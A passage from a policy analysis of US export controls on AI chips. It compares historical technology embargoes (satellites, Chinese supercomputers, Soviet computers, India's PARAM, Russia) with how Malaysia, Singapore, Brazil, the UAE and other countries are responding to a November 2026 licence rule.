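| Satellite operators using Chinese rockets: American satellites and parts, from 1999 | European satellites sold as free of controlled American parts | About six years |
| Chinese supercomputer centres: Intel processors, 2015 | Sunway TaihuLight, then Chinese accelerators for Tianhe-2 | One to three years |
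| Soviet Union: Western computers, from about 1950 | Copies of IBM's System/360 | Most of a decade after the original |
| India: an advanced Cray supercomputer, 1980s | PARAM 8000 | About three years from the start of the project |
| Russia: advanced chips, from 2022 | No comparable domestic chips so far | Not achieved |

#### Satellites

In 1999 the United States began to regulate commercial satellites as weapons, after an investigation into American companies' dealings with Chinese rocket makers. Operators could no longer count on permission to launch a satellite with American parts on a cheap Chinese rocket. The French company Alcatel designed a satellite without controlled American parts, and the first one flew on a Chinese rocket in 2005.

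This is the best example of a broad American restriction creating business for a competitor. But Europe already had a strong satellite industry and had to replace only certain components, which it did not fully manage to do. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex settled charges over unlicensed exports of parts that had ended up in such satellites, and Thales Alenia discontinued the line. The satellites were meant to avoid American parts but still depended on them, much as Huawei's Ascend chips depended on Taiwanese dies.

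AI chips differ from satellites because, under the foreign direct product rule, a European company could not escape the controls just by replacing components. The satellite case is a better guide to what a buyer in Brazil or Thailand might do if another country already had a good product to sell.

#### Chinese supercomputers

In February 2015 BIS put four Chinese institutions connected with the Tianhe supercomputers on the Entity List, saying the machines supported work on nuclear explosives. Intel could not supply the processors for a planned upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. Sixteen months later, China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors. Its speed in the TOP500 ranking was 93 petaflops, nearly three times that of Tianhe-2.

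The ban did not start this project, although people often cite the machine as proof that the ban backfired. Sixteen months is too short to design a processor and build a machine around it, and a Chinese supercomputer had already used an earlier processor from the same family in 2011. The ban may have brought the project more money and attention.

The Tianhe-2 upgrade is a better test of the ban. China's National University of Defense Technology developed its own accelerators to replace the Intel ones, and the upgraded machine appeared in the June 2018 TOP500 list at almost twice its old speed. The ban therefore seems to have delayed the upgrade by two or three years and led China to build a substitute. The machine still used Intel main processors bought before the ban.

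These cases involve the same country as today's controls and a similar technology, but the scale is very different. TaihuLight needed about 41,000 processors, once, for a government that did not have to make a profit. Huawei needs to make more than a million chips a year for customers who compare them with Nvidia's. Chinese supercomputer developers could also still order many foreign goods. According to Cao and colleagues, Washington did not blacklist the chip designer Sunway Microelectronics or the Wuxi centre that houses TaihuLight until 2021.

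#### Soviet computing

The Soviet Union faced joint export controls, through CoCom, from about 1950. Soviet engineers designed capable computers of their own in the 1950s and 1960s. But at the end of the 1960s, the government decided to build a family of machines compatible with IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first of these machines appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

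Copying gave Soviet users access to a large stock of Western software, but it also tied them to designs that were several years old, and they remained behind for the rest of the Soviet period. Diversion also continued. In 1983, customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of an American VAX computer system that a smuggler was trying to send to the Soviet Union.

The embargo does not fully explain why the Soviet Union fell behind, because Soviet factories also had trouble making reliable components in quantity and had little reason to listen to customers. China has fiercely competitive companies and a huge commercial market. But like the Soviet Union, it could succeed in copying a product and still fall behind because the original improves faster, and forecasts of Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's predict this outcome.

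#### India's PARAM

In the 1980s the US government was concerned about nuclear and missile research, so it refused to let India buy the Cray supercomputer it wanted and approved a less powerful one for weather forecasting. India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in 1988 and completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991.

The Indian engineers connected many small processors rather than making one to rival Cray's. They used transputers, made by the British company Inmos, and wrote software to divide work among them. Huawei's large Ascend systems follow a similar strategy. But India could buy its processors abroad, whereas the current controls cover the chips themselves. A third country that wanted to repeat India's success with advanced AI chips would need a supplier outside American control, most obviously China.

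#### Russia after 2022

Russia is the clearest contrary case. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan restricted sales of advanced chips. Russian companies had designed processors called Baikal and Elbrus, but they relied on TSMC to make them, and TSMC stopped. Russian factories could produce chips only with technology about two decades old. Russia bought Western chips through intermediaries in places such as Hong Kong, Turkey and Central Asia instead of replacing them with its own.

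Liu and colleagues cite Egorov and others, who found that the export bans reduced Russian imports and harmed Russian companies. Their research did not cover innovation, so it can't show whether Russian engineers tried harder. But a strong incentive was not enough to create an advanced chip industry in Russia within a few years.

Diversion probably also weakened the incentive to build domestic substitutes. Missiles and drones need relatively few chips, many of them found in household products, so smugglers could meet much of the military demand. China's AI companies need far more chips, and the best ones, so smuggling is less able to meet their demand and domestic substitutes are more valuable.

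### When substitution succeeds

The effect of an export control seems to depend heavily on whether other suppliers join it. Satellite operators could turn to a European company and India could turn to a British one, but Russia had lost nearly all its lawful suppliers of advanced chips. The controls on China fall between these extremes. No other country can lawfully sell China a chip as good as Nvidia's best, but for several years China could buy chipmaking equipment from Europe and Japan.

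The difficulty of the technology matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues cite Juhász, who found that France adopted mechanised cotton spinning faster in areas that a blockade during the Napoleonic Wars shielded from British competition. The effect lasted, but a good workshop could copy a spinning machine. China's engineers have to reproduce a supply chain that several countries built together over decades and whose best products improve every year.

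Market size gives China an advantage that the Soviet Union, India and Russia lacked. A factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars, so it makes sense only if it can sell chips in very large numbers. China's market is large enough to support such a factory, unlike those of Indonesia and Malaysia.

As with TaihuLight, a substitute follows an embargo sooner when work on it is already under way. Huawei had been designing AI chips for years before October 2022, so its progress since then is partly due to earlier investment.

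Five cases are too few to establish how much weight each factor deserves. People also remember embargoes that produced a famous machine better than those that produced nothing, which makes denial look more self-defeating than it probably is. Still, the cases suggest different risks for China and for third countries. China has the market, the money and the head start to build substitutes, but the technology it needs is the hardest to build. Third countries lack nearly all of these advantages, so they are more likely to look for another seller, as the satellite operators did.

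## Third countries' responses: compliance, Chinese suppliers and national chip programmes

Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have largely complied with US licence requirements, while Thailand, Indonesia and Egypt have not clearly committed themselves. Brazil has moved furthest towards Huawei, but it announced its main project with the company three months before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences for Brazil. No third country has produced an AI chip that could replace Nvidia's best. So far, there is little evidence that restrictions drive third countries to substitutes, but the November 2026 rule is less than three weeks old, and governments can take years to choose a supplier and build a data centre.

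A country can comply with the restrictions, buy from China or develop its own chips, and many will do some of each. Officials' statements are weak evidence of how a country is responding, because a threat to buy from Huawei may be a way to get better terms from Washington. A signed contract is stronger evidence, and chips running in a data centre are stronger still. Dates also matter, because a purchase that a government planned before a restriction can't be a response to it.

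| Country | US licences needed since | Main response so far | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | November 2026 | Comply | Told data centres to follow the US rule |
| Singapore | November 2026 | Comply | Offered to help with US inspections |
| Thailand | November 2026 | Undecided | Reviewing the rule |
| Indonesia | November 2026 | Unclear | Police searched Megaspeed's office after an FBI request |
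| Brazil | November 2026 | Buy from both sides | Huawei project and a tender that Nvidia is expected to win |
| United Arab Emirates | November 2023 | Comply | Accepted US security conditions |
| Egypt | November 2023 | Undecided | Received a proposal from Huawei |
| India | No requirement | Buy American, develop its own | Public AI programme runs on American chips |
| European Union | No requirement | Buy American, develop its own | Largest supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips |

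### Southeast Asian governments

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 drew protests but led to few changes in purchasing. Poland, for example, complained about being in the middle tier when Germany was in the top one. The United States dropped the rule after four months, before any buyer had reached a cap, so it never showed how buyers would respond to the limits.

Malaysia has more at stake than most countries. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment, over a third of all the investment it approved (Mustaffa, *Sudden chill amid a boom*, 2026). Four days before BIS released its new rule, the government was already considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). After the release, the trade minister, Johari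 Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply and said the rule would give investors "clear direction". He also said Malaysia had seen no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

In The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim says Malaysia would let Washington require American companies to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He would not agree to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. His description is puzzling because the November rule concerns chips going into Malaysia, not out of it. He may have been thinking of the wider trade negotiations, since he referred to "existing agreements" and had raised the subject with the US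 trade representative.

His position makes sense given the sources of Malaysia's foreign investment. The United States was the largest investor in those nine months, with about RM60 billion, but China and Singapore each invested about RM38 billion. Seer and Tseng, in *Courting the "compute neutrals"*, call Malaysia a "compute neutral" because it accepts data-centre investment from both the United States and China. They cite a joint venture between Malaysia's YTL and China's GDS that uses Nvidia's Blackwell servers.

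Singapore can comply more easily. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) cites 2025 figures showing that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue, but that only 1 per cent of the chips were used there. Most of the rest never enter the country. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against companies that use it to get around them. He offered to help American officials check how companies use their chips.

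In return, Singapore wants easier access for its own companies. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that its digital minister, Josephine Teo, is seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. She met the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, on 17 November, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements. The government also defended the country's reputation as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). There is still some resentment. The Singaporean analyst Kevin Chen argues in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* (2026) that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone over chips, even at its partners' expense.

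Thailand is reviewing the rule. Indonesia's clearest cooperation with Washington has been the police search of Megaspeed's office, but that is little evidence of whose chips Indonesian companies will buy.

### Investors and American cloud companies

Investors reacted faster than governments. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in two Malaysian contractors that work on data centres, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each fell by more than 19 per cent at their lowest point on 17 November. The fall suggests that investors expected less construction, but it does not show which chips would go into the data centres that do get built.

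A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become "more selective" but had not left, and that projects with mostly Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A source in Shanghai said that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never materialise.

If half of the planned capacity disappears, as forecast, the rule will be only part of the reason, because many of these projects were already doubtful. Malaysia's 117 data centres could draw up to 23,500 megawatts, more than Peninsular Malaysia's peak demand in 2024 (about 20,000 megawatts). The same source explained that operators sometimes reserve far more electricity than they need, because locking in the price can be worth more than the penalty for not using it.

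American cloud companies should gain from the five-country licence requirement because sales to them are exempt. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) quotes an industry source who expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to face the least disruption in Thailand. Local operators will have to pay for customer checks and wait longer for chips. They may also have to turn away some Chinese customers, which would leave expensive equipment idle.

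Critics of the controls tend to overlook that buyers can comply by renting chips from American cloud companies. A Thai bank that can't get Nvidia chips quickly from a Thai data centre can rent them from Microsoft in the same city. The bank remains a customer for American chips, so Huawei gains nothing. The Thai data centre loses the business, which hurts Thailand and may cause political trouble later.

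The source also predicts that Chinese cloud companies in Thailand will turn to Chinese chips. If they do, Huawei's sales in Thailand will rise even if no Thai buyer switches. To tell whether restrictions change third countries' choices, analysts will need to separate these purchases from those of local companies.

### Brazil

Brazil's government was working with both the US and China before the new rule. In August 2026 it announced about 2.3 billion reais ($444 million) of AI investment. China Economic Review's *Brazil splits new supercomputer project between US, China* (2026) reports that 1.3 billion reais would go to a project in Rio de Janeiro with Huawei and the Chinese AI company iFlytek, mainly to develop language models. Another 1 billion would buy a supercomputer through a tender that officials expected Nvidia to win.

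It isn't clear which chips the Rio project will use, and part of the money may go elsewhere. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA* (2026) says that the 1.3 billion reais also covers chip development. But suppose that each sum bought nothing except chips, at the prices Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B300, and that a B300 counts for 2.3 H100s, like the older B200:

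Huawei: $251 million ÷ $20,000 ≈ 12,500 chips ≈ 6,300 H100e

Nvidia: $193 million ÷ $40,000 ≈ 4,800 chips ≈ 11,000 H100e

Even in this extreme case, the American part of the plan would provide more computing power for less money. Huawei's limited output would not prevent such a deal, since 12,500 chips would be about 4 per cent of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. Huawei could supply several projects of this size, but not a country that wanted hundreds of thousands of chips.

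Price also helps explain the Chinese companies' progress. On the day BIS released its rule, C-Level Folha's *IA chinesa avança no Brasil com preço da nuvem 40% menor* (2026) reported that they were gaining ground in Brazil with government contracts and cloud prices 40 per cent lower. Tencent had launched an AI platform there, and Alibaba Cloud had announced that it was coming. These cloud services may run on American chips, so selling them doesn't necessarily mean selling Chinese chips.

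The government first responded to the rule by assessing its impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). On 3 December, *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* (Machado da Costa, 2026) reported that Serpro, the state-owned data-processing company, had finished testing Huawei equipment and was negotiating its installation in federal systems. This is the best evidence so far of a country under the new requirement moving towards Chinese chips. Serpro probably began its tests before 16 November, since two weeks is a short time to test equipment for a government. The rule may have made Serpro more eager to complete the deal, or strengthened its bargaining position with American suppliers.

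The supercomputer tender will be more informative. Queiroz (2026) reported in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo* that the choice of supplier for the 959-million-real machine had slipped from 8 October to 4 November. The government may now need American permission to receive the chips even after choosing a supplier and setting aside the money. In *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026), Queiroz sees a contradiction in a policy that aims for technological sovereignty but depends on another country's licences. Critics of the controls will have a good example if BIS delays the licence and Brazil gives the contract to Huawei, but not if Nvidia delivers the machine on time.

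### Huawei's chips abroad

Outside Brazil, most documented cases are offers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026, then withdrew the statement within about a day. Huawei said it had not sold any there. That July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered older Ascend chips, in the low thousands, to potential buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and that the Emirates had shown no interest.

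In June 2026 Huawei was still only "considering" deploying Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). In August it was seeking a contract to supply chips and data centres to Egypt, which alarmed Washington (InfoMoney, 2026, *Huawei mira contrato de IA no Egito e abre nova frente*). Egypt fits the critics' argument better than Brazil does because it has needed US licences since November 2023. But the evidence is only a proposal by Huawei, which would presumably have made it even without the licence requirement.

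Malaysia's reversal came soon after BIS threatened buyers of Ascend chips. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance on General Prohibition 10, which bars people from dealing in goods they know were made or exported in violation of US rules. BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably designed Ascend chips with American software or made them with American equipment, without the necessary licence. Anyone who bought or used one could therefore be breaking US law, wherever they were. BIS first said that using the chips anywhere in the world violated the controls, but soon softened this to a warning that using them risked a violation.

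Seer and Tseng connect the guidance to Malaysia's decision to distance itself from the Ascend plan, and the timing supports them. Malaysia had signed several agreements with China only a month earlier, so the American threat seems to have outweighed good relations with Beijing. Such threats should work best on countries that also want Nvidia chips, because BIS can cut off their supply. Brazil, for example, wants both an Nvidia supercomputer and a Huawei project. Countries that Washington has already cut off have less to lose, so threats should influence them less.

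The guidance also makes Huawei's weak foreign sales harder to interpret. Buyers may prefer Nvidia or fear American penalties, or Huawei may be keeping its chips for Chinese customers. If the main reason is a lack of supply, sales could rise quickly once Chinese factories can make more memory, but a larger supply won't help Huawei much if buyers prefer American chips.

### National chip programmes

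Governments in India, Europe and the Gulf have their own chip programmes. Most of these programmes began before the export restrictions that are said to have caused them, and all depend on foreign factories to make their most advanced designs.

India approved its semiconductor programme, worth about $10 billion, in December 2021, ten months before the first US controls on AI chips. Its largest planned factory, which Tata is building with the Taiwanese company Powerchip, will make chips at 28 nanometres and above, a level that TSMC reached in 2011. Such chips are useful for cars and household appliances but not for training AI models. The state research centre that built the PARAM supercomputer has designed a more advanced processor, AUM, for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. AUM is not ready, and because it is a general-purpose processor, it would not replace an Nvidia chip. India's public AI programme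 had secured about 38,000 AI chips by late 2025, almost all of them American-designed.

The European Union started its processor programme in 2018 because it did not want its supercomputers to depend on foreign suppliers. The programme's main product, SiPearl's Rhea1, which TSMC makes, reached the final design stage in 2025, several years late. Europe's most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The European Chips Act, which the Commission proposed in February 2022, was meant to raise the Union's share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission forecast a share of 11.7 per cent, and most of that would be ordinary chips.

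Gulf states have more money but have mostly spent it on American chip designs. In July 2023 the Emirati company G42 agreed to build a network of supercomputers with Cerebras, a Californian company that designs very large AI chips and has TSMC make them. Cerebras gives the Emirates an alternative to Nvidia, but its chips are also subject to American export law.

Malaysia's chip programme is the most plausible example of a response to a threatened restriction. In March 2025, while the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, the government agreed to pay the British chip designer Arm $250 million over ten years for designs and training, so that local companies could develop AI chips. But Malaysia was already moving in this direction, having published a national semiconductor strategy in May 2024. In August 2025, the Malaysian company SkyeChip announced a small AI processor for devices such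 as cameras and robots, which need far less computing power than a data centre.

Restrictions may still affect these programmes, because a government that has seen how quickly Washington can change the rules may spend more or keep a failing project alive. If countries that need licences increase their spending faster over the next few years than similar countries that don't, that might be evidence of this effect. Even then, most of the new money could go to designing chips that TSMC manufactures, because none of these countries has a factory that can make them.

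### Access on conditions

Some supporters of the controls argue that licences can tie countries more closely to American suppliers if Washington offers plenty of chips to governments that accept its terms. The United Arab Emirates provides the best evidence. BIS began requiring licences for exports to the country in November 2023. The next month, G42's chief executive told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 also sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under an agreement that included security commitments to both governments.

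In May 2025 Washington and Abu Dhabi announced plans for a vast data-centre campus, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, most of them for American companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

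China could not have matched the larger offer. Even if all 500,000 chips were B200s, they would provide about 1.1 million H100e a year, more than Huawei's entire estimated output in 2026. Once a company has filled its data centres with Nvidia's chips and written its software for them, switching becomes expensive. The company has a further reason to keep its promises because it fears losing the next shipment.

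The Gulf states are unusual, though, because they can pay for enormous data centres and have offered to invest heavily in the United States, which gave Washington good reasons to negotiate with them. The Emirates' earlier ties with Huawei may also have helped them get a better deal. If other governments draw that lesson, they may start talks with Huawei mainly to get Washington's attention, and this could be part of the reason for Serpro's negotiations in Brazil. Large shipments to the Gulf also create a security risk, because they give smugglers more chips to divert and Chinese companies more to rent.

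Seer and Tseng want Washington to try a version of this approach in Malaysia, where data centres would disclose their supply chains and customers in return for a place on a list of trusted operators. The aim is to keep stricter controls from pushing Malaysia closer to China. The November 2026 rule is less attractive to Malaysian companies, which have to apply for licences case by case while their American competitors only file reports. Singapore's talks with BIS may show whether Washington will offer a smaller country terms like those it gave the Gulf.
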